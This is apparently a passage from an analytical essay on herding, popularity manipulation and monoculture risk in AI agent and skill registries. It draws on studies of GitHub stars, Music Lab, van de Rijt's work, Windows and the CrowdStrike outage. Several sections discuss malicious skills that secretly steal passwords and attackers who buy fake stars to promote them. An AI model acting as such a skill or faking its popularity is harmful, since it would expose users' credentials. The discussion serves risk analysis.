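Thirty years later, two larger experiments found no such effect. In the first, reported in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2026) added GitHub stars to 100 randomly chosen packages out of 622 newly listed Python packages (bundles of reusable code). Acquaintances gave each of the 100 about 20 stars, and 25 packages also got 50 stars that the researchers had bought. The typical control package had no stars. Over the following months, the starred packages gained no more downloads than the others.

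In the second experiment, Shen and colleagues wrote a script that downloaded each of 4,823 randomly chosen packages 100 times. This raised the median package's count from about 20 to about 100. Another 19,142 packages served as controls. The gap between the two groups stayed at 72 to 75 downloads for four months. It would have kept growing if the inflated counts had led more people to download the packages.

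This is strong evidence about the typical package but little evidence about the rare, enormous successes, on which a registry's safety mostly depends. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on the median package ran from −0.1 to 0.1 downloads a day. For the effect on the average, which depends on a few enormous successes, it ran from 2,513 fewer downloads a day to 4,211 more.

Other features of the experiments also limit what the null results can show. The interventions were small for ethical reasons, and 69 stars is far fewer than OpenClaw's hundreds of thousands. Many developers may also never have seen the inflated download counts, because the Python registry's own project pages don't display them.

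Shen and colleagues think developers really are harder to sway than music listeners. A bad package can break a developer's own product, so developers have good reason to read the documentation and check whether anyone maintains the code. They may also have learned to distrust stars, which can be bought for as little as ten cents each. Shen and colleagues point to an earlier experiment on a news site, where fake upvotes raised later ratings in general but not for posts about information technology.

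This defence depends on somebody checking. Shen and colleagues note that coding agents often select and install packages with little human oversight. Their results may therefore not carry over to agents. Other researchers have since tested agents in a repetition of Music Lab.

### What software download records show

Records of ordinary downloads cover much larger differences in popularity than an ethical experiment could create, but popular programs also differ from unpopular ones in many other ways.

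Duan, Gu and Whinston (2005), in *Analysis of Herding on the Internet*, collected daily figures from CNET Download.com, a large library of free and trial software. They compared each program with itself over 24 days to allow for lasting differences in quality. Among programs for removing spyware and adware, each extra million past downloads was associated with a rise of about 4.5 percentage points in a new program's daily market share. The association weakened as the program got older, and if it kept falling at the same rate it would disappear after about 650 days. Neither user ratings nor the arrival of a professional review had a detectable effect.

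Comparing a program with itself over time removes the effect of its fixed quality but not the effect of news about it. If a magazine recommends a program, its total downloads and its daily share may both rise even if no one looks at the download counter. A program's average rating probably changes little in 24 days, so the test could easily have missed an effect of ratings.

The full study, *Informational Cascades and Software Adoption on the Internet* (Duan, Gu and Whinston, 2009), found that adoption jumped or dropped suddenly when a program's download rank changed. Cascade theory predicts such jumps, but a program that rises in the ranking may also move up the page, and the song experiments show how much page position can matter. User reviews had no effect on adoption of the most popular product, but their effect was larger for lower-ranked products. This pattern remained after Duan and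 colleagues controlled for other explanations, including word of mouth and the benefits of using what others use.

If the same is true of agents, a review that warns of a flaw would have the least influence on the product with the most users, which would be bad for safety. A less worrying explanation may be that people already know the leading product from elsewhere, so they learn little from one more review. Researchers would have to vary a leading product's reviews at random to find out whether this is the reason.

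### Facebook apps and the pull of recent popularity

Facebook opened to outside apps in May 2007. *The Spontaneous Emergence of Social Influence in Online Systems* (Onnela and Reed-Tsochas, 2009) tracked hourly installations of 2,705 apps, nearly all that existed, for seven weeks that summer. The installations totaled about 104 million. Facebook notified users when a friend installed an app, and anyone could see a list of all apps ranked by popularity.

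Onnela and Reed-Tsochas had no control group, so they looked for signs of copying in how much installations fluctuated. If users decide independently, their choices partly cancel out, so an app that averages 100 times as many installations as another has fluctuations only 10 times as large, compared with 100 times if users all act together. In general, the standard deviation is proportional to the average raised to a power α, which is 0.5 for fully independent decisions and 1 for fully correlated ones.

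For apps with fewer than about 55 new installations a day, α was about 0.55, so users seemed to decide almost independently. Above that level, it was about 0.85. Onnela and Reed-Tsochas argue that passing 55 installations a day does not by itself make an app take off. They built artificial apps by joining the growth of whichever real app held a given rank each hour. If popularity alone triggered the change in α, the artificial apps should have shown it too, but they did not.

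The break could also appear without any copying. Suppose every user decides alone, but an app's expected installations rise and fall with the time of day. If μ is the average number of installations per hour and c is the size of these swings relative to the average, the variance is

μ + c²μ².

The first term dominates for small apps, giving an α of 0.5, and the second for large apps, giving an α close to 1. They are equal when μ = 1/c². A threshold of 55 installations a day, or 2.3 an hour, would require swings of about 66% of the average. Such swings are large but plausible for new apps on a site with quiet nights and busy evenings, so the Facebook threshold is weak evidence that people start copying once an app becomes popular enough.

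A later model of the same data asks which kind of popularity people might have been following. Gleeson, Cellai and colleagues (2013), in *A Simple Generative Model of Collective Online Behaviour*, simulated users who choose app i at time t with probability

p_i(t) = γ·p_i^c(t) + (1 − γ)·p_i^r(t).

Here p_i^c is proportional to the app's total installations so far, and p_i^r to its recent installations, with older ones counting for less. The parameter γ sets the weight on the total. The model uses real data for each app's first week, because apps behaved too differently just after launch for a simple rule to describe.

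When simulated users followed only total installations, the biggest apps grew too big and new apps grew too slowly. When they followed only recent installations, with a memory that faded over about 50 hours, the model matched both the final spread of popularity and the way apps grew. With a five-hour memory, the model still matched the final spread fairly well but not the growth. We can therefore learn little about how people chose apps from a lopsided download chart at a single moment.

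An established leader is less protected when users follow recent popularity rather than total installations, because old installations stop attracting users once new ones slow down. If people choose agents this way, lock-in would be weaker than star counts suggest, but a burst of attention like OpenClaw's 25,000 stars in a day would matter more. However, Facebook's notifications showed users recent installations, so the two-day memory may be a product of the site's design. Gleeson and colleagues also acknowledge that influence is hard to distinguish from the effects of friends' similar tastes or a shared environment.

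### From songs to software that can cause harm

A song has few hidden faults, because anyone who plays it for three minutes knows whether they like it. This limits how far copying can go wrong. *Observational Learning and Demand for Search Goods* models a market where people inspect products before buying them, and tests the model on the Music Lab data. In the model, either people learn how good a product is, or a "bad herd" forms and almost nobody looks at it. Bad herds are less likely for better products. The lasting mistake in such a market is to overlook a good product, because people who try a bad one don't buy it.

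Inspection also reveals some faults in software. People quickly notice when a skill is slow or often fails, so the worst skills should rarely become hits, as with the worst songs. But someone who tries a skill and sees it book meetings can't tell from that whether it leaks the calendar to a stranger. Music Lab's measure of quality would miss such a flaw too, because it was based on popularity among people who chose without seeing what others had chosen.

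If a hidden flaw is unrelated to how appealing a skill is, copying doesn't raise the average user's risk, but it does raise the chance that a large share of users are hit at once. In practice, attackers can make matters worse by faking popularity or by targeting skills that are already popular.

A ranking's recovery also helps less with software than with songs. People who downloaded a mediocre song from the inverted chart lost very little while the best songs climbed back. A malicious skill can steal passwords the first time it runs, and a later fall in its ranking doesn't undo the theft.

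## The view that popularity corrects its own mistakes

People can copy each other and still end up with the better product, as long as enough of them resist the crowd. The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that this usually happens. He agrees that popularity sways people, but finds that it rarely does so enough to keep a worse product in the lead. When a worse product does stay on top, he suspects another cause, such as rivals that few people ever see.

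### What it takes to keep a lead

Suppose people choose in turn between options A and B, and can see how many earlier people chose each one. B is better in the sense that most people would pick it if they saw nobody else's choice. According to van de Rijt, A can keep its lead only if its popularity reaches a point where

probability that the next person chooses A ≥ share of earlier choices that went to A.

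If new people choose A less often than earlier people did, A's overall share falls. A lower share makes A less attractive to whoever comes next, so the share falls again.

In van de Rijt's example, only 15% of people would choose A, the worse option, on their own, but by chance 95% of the first group chose it. If the next group gives equal weight to its own taste and to the crowd, 55% choose A, halfway between 15% and 95%. Most of that group still chooses A, but its share has begun to fall. If the two groups are the same size, A's overall share is now 75%. The group after that chooses A only 45% of the time, so B is ahead among new choosers.

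Under this rule, A's share always drifts back towards 15%, because the point halfway between 15% and any higher share is lower than that share. It also drifts back, but more slowly, if people give the crowd 90% of the weight. Lock-in therefore requires people to respond to a majority out of proportion to its size.

Yang and Grenier's *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices* models how people respond to an option's popularity. In its simulations, someone who relies only on the crowd picks an option with 75% support 90% of the time. If 30% of people would choose option A unaided, the paper's formula allows A to lock in as the majority choice only when people put at least 73% of the weight on the crowd. At a weight of 80%, A can hold about 83% of choices indefinitely once its share has passed 57%.

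### A second look at earlier experiments

Van de Rijt applied his condition to published experiments in which people saw misleading evidence of what others had chosen. The table gives some of the results, with A as the option the crowd seemed to favour. In the petition and crowdfunding experiments, the two options were equally good, so 50% would mean the crowd had no influence.

| Choice | Earlier choices for A | Next people choosing A |
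|---|---|---|
| Matching lines, everyone else wrong | 100% | 37% |
| Matching lines, one other person right | 87.5% | 9% |
| Urns, large wrong majority | 90% | 77% |
| Urns, smaller wrong majority | 64% | 57% |
| Petitions, over a million signatures or under 100 | 99% | 52% |
| Crowdfunding, four early donations or none | 100% | 89% |
| Crowdfunding, four early donations or one | 80% | 66% |
| Wine spiked with vinegar or plain wine | 88% | 17% |

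A's share fell every time, but the rows that start at 100% are weak evidence because a single dissenter is enough to bring the share down. In the model with 80% of the weight on the crowd, for example, 86% of people would follow a unanimous crowd, yet A would still lock in at 83%. The rows with smaller majorities are better evidence. They include the urn experiment by Goeree and colleagues, where theory predicted permanent cascades.

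Music Lab, the song-download experiment, provides data on whole sequences of choices. Van de Rijt split the downloads in each of its 16 influence worlds into an earlier and a later half, then compared each half with the ranking from people who had chosen independently. The later half matched that ranking better in 15 of the 16 worlds. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, however, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) found no such reliable correction when AI agents made the choices.

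The correction was nearly complete where the site showed download counts but shuffled the songs. The average rank correlation with the independent ranking rose from 0.63 to 0.78, and independent choices would have given about 0.79. Where the site also sorted songs by popularity, the correlation rose only from 0.57 to 0.66, compared with 0.75 for independent choices. A registry that sorts by downloads is more like the second layout.

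Van de Rijt also interprets the inverted chart differently from Salganik and Watts, who reported that false popularity became real for most songs. The inversion put the worse song ahead in 20 pairs, and in all of them the better song was catching up when the experiment stopped. The recovery was still incomplete, though. Among the later visitors, the best song got 99 downloads and the worst got 58 in one world, but in the other they got 75 and 74.

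This kind of correction restores the order of the ranking but does not spread users more evenly. Van de Rijt accepts that copying made the gaps between songs larger than independent choice would have. The best skill in a market could therefore reliably rank first and still have far more users than would have chosen it independently, all exposed to any flaw in it.

### A longer experiment

Van de Rijt ran a longer experiment because the earlier ones ended too soon to show where popularity would settle. He recruited 5,068 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and gave them seven choices between two options, such as two wallpapers, two pieces of music or two environmental ideas. He picked pairs that were hard to choose between, to make people as likely as possible to copy others. Among people who saw no popularity counts, between 31% and 41% chose the less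 popular option, A.

Most participants did see counts, which began with a fake lead for A of roughly 120 to 8. The first 100 people chose A about half the time, and the next 100 chose it somewhat less often. Most of the roughly 3,250 people who then answered each question chose B. This pattern held for all seven questions, and A's final share of the choices made with counts shown was within five percentage points of its share without them.

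This is the best evidence for self-correction, because the experiment ran long enough to show the lead disappearing. But participants earned a dollar whichever option they chose, and they saw both options side by side with equal prominence, which made their task easier than choosing a skill from a long list.

The fake lead was also small compared with the number of people who came later. If 60% of new choosers pick B, every 100 of them reduce A's lead by 20, so a lead of about 110 takes about 550 people to erase. An average skill in ClawHub's top 1% leads a newcomer by about 20,000 downloads, which would take about 100,000 people to erase at that rate. Copying would slow the correction further. Van de Rijt acknowledges that correction can take a long time, and that people who manipulate popularity can profit in the meantime.

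### Harder questions

Wrong majorities lasted longer in a later experiment that van de Rijt and Vincenz Frey reported in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making*. They asked people factual questions with two possible answers, such as which of two shapes had the larger area. In some online groups, 100 people answered in turn, each after seeing the earlier answers. According to *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020), a summary by the European University Institute, the groups eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but when the first few people got a hard question wrong, the majority was still wrong after 100 answers.

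A hundred people would not have erased the fake lead in the longer experiment either, but the lead there began as only a few votes, so there was plenty of time to overturn it. People also gave earlier answers more weight when there were more of them. This complicates the lock-in condition, which depends only on an option's share and is therefore the same for 9 choices out of 10 as for 9,000 out of 10,000.

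Frey and van de Rijt calculated when a wrong majority can sustain itself. At one strength of influence in their model, it can persist on a question that 40% of people would get wrong on their own, but not on one that 30% would. With stronger influence, it can persist on both. Comparing two agents after a short trial is probably more like the harder question, at least when the agents differ mainly in how they behave in unusual conditions.

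*The marginal majority effect*, a later paper by Gelastopoulos, Analytis, van de Rijt and colleagues, reports another way for a worse option to lock in. The chance of someone choosing an option can jump when it overtakes its rival. Suppose people would prefer B if they saw no counts, but 45% choose A when it is just behind and 55% when it is just ahead. If A gets ahead by luck, it can then stay ahead with about 55% of choices. A registry that lists the leader first could cause a jump like this.

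### Films with false ratings

The video-on-demand experiment by Godinho de Matos et al. tested false popularity on paying customers. For 24 weeks in 2012, a telecommunications company offered a menu of 15 popular films, sorted by how many "likes" each had recently received. In randomly chosen weeks, it swapped the like counts of some films and reordered the menu to match. During the experiment, 22,043 customers rented films from the menu, at $1.30 to $5.20 each.

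At first, using false counts to move a film up one place raised its weekly rentals by about 4%. However, a wrongly promoted film received about a third fewer new likes than a film that had earned the same place, while a wrongly demoted film received 30% more. A menu sorted by recent likes would therefore tend to move both films back towards their true positions.

Customers probably resisted because they already knew something about the films. A false move had an 84% smaller effect among the quarter of films with the most votes on the film database IMDb than among the rest.

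Sales of the manipulated films returned to normal within about four weeks, but the company had reversed each swap after one week. The recovery therefore shows only that a brief manipulation did no lasting damage, though the pattern of new likes suggests that customers might have overcome a false count left in place. Customers could also judge a film by watching it. The menu left out old likes, whereas a counter of total downloads keeps every old download, including fake ones.

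### Bought stars on GitHub

Attackers and ambitious developers have run a much larger test by buying stars on GitHub. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2026), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, looked for such purchases among 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024. Their detection tool, StarScout, searches for two patterns:

- **Throwaway accounts.** An account stars one project, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and is never active again.
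- **Accounts that move together.** At least 50 accounts star at least 10 of the same projects, with each project receiving stars from at least half of the group within 30 days.

The second pattern is hard for sellers to avoid because, even if they disguise individual accounts, they still have to deliver the stars on time. It accounted for 4.9 million of the roughly 6 million suspected fake stars, and the other 1.1 million came from throwaway accounts.

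Fake accounts also star well-known projects to look genuine, so a project can have fake stars without having bought them. To exclude such projects, He and colleagues counted a project as having run a campaign only if it gained more than 50 suspected fake stars in one month, most of its new stars that month were suspected fakes, and suspected fakes made up over 10% of its total. This left 18,617 projects with 3.8 million suspected fake stars. Of the projects that gained at least 50 stars in July 2024, about one in six had run a campaign at some point.

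Two checks suggest that the tool works. It found 81% of the projects in a malware campaign that other researchers had already exposed. By January 2025, 90% of the projects it identified had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. The tool may still have wrongly identified some of the remaining projects.

He and colleagues then compared each project with itself from month to month to see whether fake stars attracted real ones. A project that gained 10% more fake stars in one month tended to gain 0.7% more real stars the next month and 0.3% more the month after. From then on, it tended to gain about 0.4% fewer real stars. The effect of real stars was about five times as large in the first two months and stayed positive. Fake stars therefore seem to have helped a project for less than two months and then hurt it, perhaps because visitors found little activity there.

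This fits the self-correction view and the experiment by Shen and colleagues, in which bought stars brought no extra downloads. But the figures are correlations. Developers who buy stars may also be worse at maintaining their projects, and so would have ended up with fewer real stars anyway. The figures also measure later stars rather than use.

The bigger problem is that the correction comes too slowly. About 84% of the projects with fake-star campaigns were active for less than ten days, and most seem to have been malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. Fake stars become a liability after two months, which is too late to matter to an attacker who needs only ten days. Many of these projects probably disappeared because GitHub removed them, not because users corrected their own mistake.

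### Where van de Rijt expects lock-in

Van de Rijt limits his claim to cases where popularity affects people only as information or social pressure. He expects that a worse option can last if its popularity makes it more useful, keeps people from seeing its rivals, or leads to penalties for choosing something else. Agents and skills meet these conditions to different degrees.

Compatibility benefits make agent software such as OpenClaw more useful as it becomes more popular. In the earlier example, the 15% who would choose A unaided could grow to a majority as A spreads, and then nothing would reduce its share. Most skills don't become more useful as they spread. A calendar skill books meetings equally well with ten users or ten thousand, so self-correction should work better for skills than for the agent software they run on.

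Hidden alternatives are a greater danger for skills. Van de Rijt tested their effect in another version of his experiment, where each person saw only the options that two randomly chosen earlier participants had picked. If both had picked A, the computer chose A automatically. With 93% of earlier choices going to A, only 13% of people would get a choice. The worse option locked in for two of the seven questions, which never happened when everyone saw both options.

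A short calculation shows why. Let x be A's share of earlier choices and q the chance that someone who sees both options picks A. A's share among new choices is then

x² + 2x(1 − x)q.

This is at least x whenever q is at least one half. To hold a 93% share, A needs to be picked by only half of the few new choosers who see both options, whereas it would need 93% of all new choosers if everyone saw both.

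Prompts often spread in a similar way, because people tend to find a prompt through somebody who already uses it. Skills are a less extreme case, since anyone can scroll down ClawHub's list. Van de Rijt thinks ranked lists usually allow correction, because neighbouring items get almost equal attention and a better one can climb a place at a time. That is plausible for Music Lab's 48 songs, but much less so for a new skill that starts below 60,000 others, or for an agent that considers only the first few search results.

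The penalty for not making the popular choice depends on who is choosing. A hobbyist who installs an obscure skill faces no social penalty. An employee may need permission to use anything outside the company's approved list, and a manager may be blamed more for an unusual choice that fails than for a popular one that fails. Companies may therefore keep a popular agent longer than their own judgement would suggest.

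### Flaws that users cannot see

Self-correction also requires people to notice that the popular option is worse. The tasters in the wine experiment could taste the vinegar, so they ignored the high ratings. People using an AI agent with a hidden security flaw usually can't detect the flaw through use.

A skill that secretly copies passwords is the better one by van de Rijt's definition if it has the clearest instructions and books meetings fastest. If 60% of people would choose it unaided, the halfway rule moves its share towards 60% from any starting point, so self-correction would help the malicious skill recover from a slow start.

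This changes once somebody finds the flaw and tells others. Few people would knowingly choose a skill that steals passwords, so the unaided share should collapse and new installations should fall quickly. He and colleagues describe a malicious project that had 111 stars, at least 109 of them probably fake. An apparent victim had posted a warning on its page. But somebody has to connect the harm to its source. If a criminal uses a stolen password weeks later, its owner may have no reason to suspect a calendar skill.

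If one user in 1,000 noticed such a theft and traced it to the skill, and half of those users reported it, the first report would come after about 2,000 installations on average. A popular skill would reach that number sooner, perhaps within a day, so popularity can speed up discovery. But many more people may also install a popular skill between the first report and when others believe that report.

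## The view that a common agent is worth the shared risk

Someone can accept that adopters copy each other and that bad choices take a long time to correct, and still want everyone to use the same agent. When many people use one agent, a repair reaches all of them, just as a flaw does. On this view, whether adopters chose the best agent matters less than whether the benefits of a shared choice exceed the harm when the agent fails everywhere at once.

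Some of these benefits come from scale. A security review costs about the same for an agent with 100 users as for one with 100,000, so the developers of a popular agent can afford more reviews. Users also find bugs sooner. Suppose a flaw causes a failure once in 100,000 tasks, each user gives the agent ten tasks a day, and the developers fix the flaw after the first failure. If 1,000 people use one agent, the failure comes after ten days on average. If the same people are split evenly among ten agents, each with a different flaw, each flaw takes an average of 100 days to appear, and users suffer ten failures instead of one.

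This only works for flaws that users run into by accident and notice. An attacker who finds the flaw first can trigger it for everyone, and a large user base gives attackers more reason to look.

The popular agent may also be the most accurate one. If so, a firm that picks a different agent for the sake of variety will make more errors, while most of the benefit goes to others.

### How one product can win without anyone being misled

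Compatibility is another reason to join the majority, and it can produce a single winner even if everyone is perfectly informed. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) studied technologies with increasing returns, meaning they become more valuable as more people adopt them. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), gives the example of an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Both sides are equally good, but everyone gains from using the same one. A chance event, such as a dog running into the road at the right moment, could decide which side they settle on.

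In the model, two kinds of adopters arrive in random order and in equal numbers. One kind naturally prefers technology A and the other prefers B. If n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters, an adopter compares

a + r·n_A with b + r·n_B,

where a and b are the values of the two technologies to that adopter with no other users, and r is the benefit from each additional user. Someone who naturally prefers B therefore chooses A once A's lead exceeds (b − a)/r.

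Suppose everyone values their favourite technology 2 points more than its rival, and each earlier user of a technology adds 0.1 points to its value. Once either technology leads by more than 20 users, everyone chooses it from then on. Until then, the lead goes up or down by one with each new adopter, like the score in a coin-tossing game, and it eventually passes 20. This takes 441 adopters on average, which would give the winner 231 users and the loser 210.

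In this account, nobody mistakes popularity for quality, so publishing test results would not prevent the outcome. Arthur also found that the outcome is hard to predict and hard to change with ordinary taxes or subsidies.

The most widely adopted option can be the worse choice in the long run. Suppose A is worth 10 points plus 0.01 for each earlier user, while B is worth 8 plus 0.05. The first adopter chooses A because it is worth more, which raises A's value to the next, so each later adopter also gets more by choosing A. Yet the 101st adopter gets 11 points from A and would have got 13 from B if the first 100 had chosen B.

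Increasing returns therefore give people a good reason to want a standard, but the market may still pick a bad one. Adopters in Arthur's model choose only once, whereas users of AI agents can switch. Skills written mostly in ordinary language may also be easier to move to rival software than conventional programs are. That would weaken lock-in, although a skill that depends on one agent's tools would still need rewriting.

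### The argument over Windows

Security specialists had a similar argument about operating systems two decades ago. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that reliance on Microsoft Windows endangered society. They cited an estimate that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Worms such as Slammer spread quickly because nearly every computer they reached had the same vulnerabilities.

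Geer and colleagues distinguished spare capacity from variety. A backup machine protects against a random fault, but an identical backup doesn't help against an attack that can reach both machines. The same applies to a firm that keeps a second copy of its AI agent in reserve. The trade association that published the report had long campaigned against Microsoft's dominance, though it said the authors had reached their conclusions independently.

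One reply was that there were too few systems to choose from. Bradner (2004) agreed that if an organisation used ten unrelated operating systems, a flaw in one would threaten only about 10% of its machines, but said it would be nearly impossible to find more than three for personal computers.

Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, later had second thoughts about it. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010), he pointed out that the Storm worm infected only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because machines with the same operating system had different firewalls, settings and updates. Similarly, a few known flaws in OpenClaw left only a small share of instances exploitable. Schneier also argued that variety is expensive, and that experts can lock down one system far better than less expert staff can configure two.

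His other objection was that two systems are little better than one, and that a mixed network is open to attacks on either. Whether this is right depends on how far an attack can spread. Suppose each operating system has a 1% chance of a successful attack each month. A network with one system has a 1% chance of losing all its machines. A network split evenly between two has about a 2% chance of losing half its machines and only a 0.01% chance of losing them all. But if one compromised machine gives the attacker access to the rest, the mixed network has about a 2% chance of losing them all, twice the risk of using one system. So variety is more useful between separate firms than among machines, or AI agents, that trust each other.

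The US Air Force faced this choice when it planned to put virtually the same software on all its new desktop computers. A workshop of experts, whose findings appear in Schneider's *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008), divided the attacks it had to worry about into three types:

- **Configuration attacks** exploit mistakes in how an administrator or user set up a machine.
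- **Technology attacks** exploit bugs in the software itself.
- **Trust attacks** exploit one machine's misplaced trust in another.

A single configuration that experts have locked down is a good defence against configuration attacks. Workshop participants believed these were the most common type, but had no data to confirm it. But uniform software makes technology attacks worse. The workshop's remedy was artificial diversity, such as randomly rearranging a program's memory layout on each machine so that the same attack doesn't work everywhere. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) concluded that combining uniform software with automated variety was a sensible defence.

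The case for common software is weaker for AI agents. Rearranging a computer's memory can stop an attack that depends on where things are stored, but it would not stop a model from following a harmful instruction in a skill. OpenClaw's users also each set up their own copy, so they are exposed to the same bugs without the benefit of a configuration locked down by experts. A company that ran the agent for its customers could provide one, which would make the case for a common agent stronger.

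### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to the software protecting its customers' Windows computers. The installed software expected 20 input fields and the update supplied 21, according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). The mismatch made the software read memory outside the permitted range, which crashed the computers.

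Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike outage affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines (Insurance Journal, 2024). It still grounded flights, took broadcasters off the air and cut people off from banking and healthcare, because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. The number of deployments that share a flaw is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it can do. LangGraph has far fewer GitHub stars than OpenClaw, but many companies run it in production, so a flaw in LangGraph might do more damage than one in OpenClaw.

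Variety in operating systems did limit the outage. Computers running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that many systems were back within hours, but the share of Windows installations online did not reach about 99% until 29 July.

The outage complicates the argument that one patch protects everyone, because the fault arrived through the same channel that normally delivers protection. Sending each update to a small group first would limit the damage from a bad one, but it would also delay the good ones for everyone else. We can't judge from one outage whether customers were wrong to share a supplier. We would have to weigh the harm it caused against the attacks that CrowdStrike's software prevented, which are much harder to count than crashed computers.

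### When a better tool makes everyone worse off

A shared tool can also do harm while working normally. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled firms that hire from the same pool of applicants. Each firm ranks the applicants using either a shared algorithm or its own recruiter. The firms then hire in random order, each choosing its highest-ranked applicant still available.

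Suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is good. The shared algorithm ranks the good applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. A firm's own recruiter ranks the good applicant first 50% of the time, second 30% and third 20%. The other two applicants appear in random order.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on the same list, so one of them gets the good applicant 80% of the time. If both use their own recruiters, the first firm succeeds 50% of the time. When it fails, it has hired one of the bad applicants, and the second firm chooses from its own separate ranking of those who remain. The good applicant is at the top of that ranking 65% of the time, which is the 50% of cases where they were already first, plus the half of the 30% where they were second and the first firm hired the person above them. One of the two firms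 therefore gets the good applicant with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.65, or 82.5%.

Each firm's own chance of hiring the good applicant is as follows:

| This firm uses | Other firm uses the algorithm | Other firm uses its recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm | 40% | 47.5% |
| Its own recruiter | 38% | 41.25% |

Each firm is better off with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore choose it, and each has a 40% chance of hiring the good applicant, compared with 41.25% if both had used their own recruiters. The best joint result comes from using one of each, which finds the good applicant 85.5% of the time, but the firm with the recruiter would want to switch to the algorithm.

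Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen under two conditions:

1. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the person at the top of either list is better on average than the person in second place on the same list. This means that the second firm prefers a fresh ranking to the next name on the first firm's list.
2. The second firm gets a better applicant on average if the first firm uses a less accurate ranking.

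If both conditions hold, then however good the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will choose even though the two firms would do better without it. This happens only when the algorithm's advantage is fairly small. If the algorithm in the example put the good applicant first 70% of the time and second 20% of the time, the firms would find that person 90% of the time by sharing it, which is better than any other arrangement.

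The conditions under which sharing an algorithm does harm don't always hold. In one standard model of ranking errors, the second firm does equally well with a new ranking or the one the first firm used, so sharing does no harm. Kleinberg and Raghavan also calculated only small losses. With three firms and four applicants, each firm's average result was 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another case, the loss was about 4%.

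*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that when every firm chooses what is best for itself, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best possible combination of tools would achieve. This holds for any number of firms and tools. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg wrote the 2021 paper.)

The proof compares the firms' actual choices with that best combination. Some of the people whom the firms would hire under the best combination are no longer available when their firm's turn comes, because earlier firms have hired them. If the people already hired account for at least half of the best combination's total value, the firms have achieved half of the best result. Otherwise, the people still available account for more than half, and each firm could expect to get at least its share of that value by switching tools.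 Since no firm wants to switch, the firms must already be getting at least that much.

The guarantee requires that no applicant has negative value and that rankings are more likely to order any two applicants correctly than incorrectly. If a shared bias breaks the second condition badly enough, the loss has no limit. Even when both conditions hold, losing half would be serious, though the loss in the worked example is only about 6%.

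*Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that when firms share an algorithm, the total result can improve dramatically if they take each other's likely choices into account instead of simply following its recommendation.

All of this depends on the firms wanting the same scarce thing, as when their agents compete to hire staff or buy a cheap flight and can get in each other's way. Using the same calendar skill usually creates no such conflict, so the main danger there is still a shared flaw.

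### Scientists who copy the best performer

Copying can reduce everyone's success even when people aren't competing, because they stop looking for something better. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated 100 research teams, each making 20 yes-or-no decisions about how to do its research. A team's score is the average contribution of its decisions, and each decision's contribution also depends on several of the team's other decisions. For example, a data-analysis method might help with one kind of animal study and be useless with another.

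In most of the reported simulations, a team has a 10% chance each round of looking at its most successful neighbour. Otherwise it either tries changing one of the decisions within its expertise or asks an AI. The AI can advise on ten of the 20 decisions, and it recommends the best-performing team's current choices on those ten. Teams adopt a change only if it improves their score. Fazelpour and colleagues ran each version 1,000 times, with and without the AI.

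The AI reduced variety, measured as the number of decisions two teams made differently over the whole run, by 25% on average. Nearly all the communities settled on a single approach even without the AI, so the loss came mostly from their agreeing sooner.

The AI improved teams' final results when the ten decisions it advised on were largely independent of the other ten and teams consulted it only occasionally or moderately often. When the two sets of decisions depended more heavily on each other, its advice helped little at best, and frequent use made the final results worse. The best team's methods often didn't suit other teams, so those teams wasted a turn by asking the AI.

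The AI raised early scores in both cases. Teams that could explore only five decisions by themselves kept a small part of that gain. For teams that could explore 15, the gain often turned into a loss, because everyone had settled on a fairly good approach before anyone found a better one. A trial that measures an agent's benefits only in the first few weeks could miss this decline.

Recommending the methods of a randomly chosen team from the top tenth helped only where the two halves were largely independent. Advice tailored to each team worked in a much wider range of conditions and often preserved variety, though the AI giving it had access to every team's decisions and the exact effect of each change. The simulation also favours ordinary AI advice, because teams instantly recognise a bad recommendation and lose only one turn. It includes no hidden flaws or sudden failures.

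A self-contained skill, such as file conversion, is like the decisions that people can copy safely. A general prompt is riskier to copy because its effect depends on the model, the tools and the owner's needs.

### How much better a common agent has to be

Whether a common agent is worth the risk depends on how much more reliable it is and how much worse it is when many copies fail together. Suppose a deployment fails with probability q each month if everyone uses the common agent, and with probability p if adopters use separate agents that fail independently. A fraction s of the common agent's failures happen all at once, and each of those does m times as much harm as an isolated failure. The common agent does less harm overall if

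q(1 − s + s·m) < p.

In the earlier repair queue example, m was about 10.5. If all of the common agent's failures were simultaneous, it would have to fail less than a tenth as often as the alternatives to be worth the shared risk. If only one in ten were simultaneous, it would have to fail about half as often. If one patch could repair every deployment immediately, m might be close to 1, and a slight advantage in reliability would be enough.

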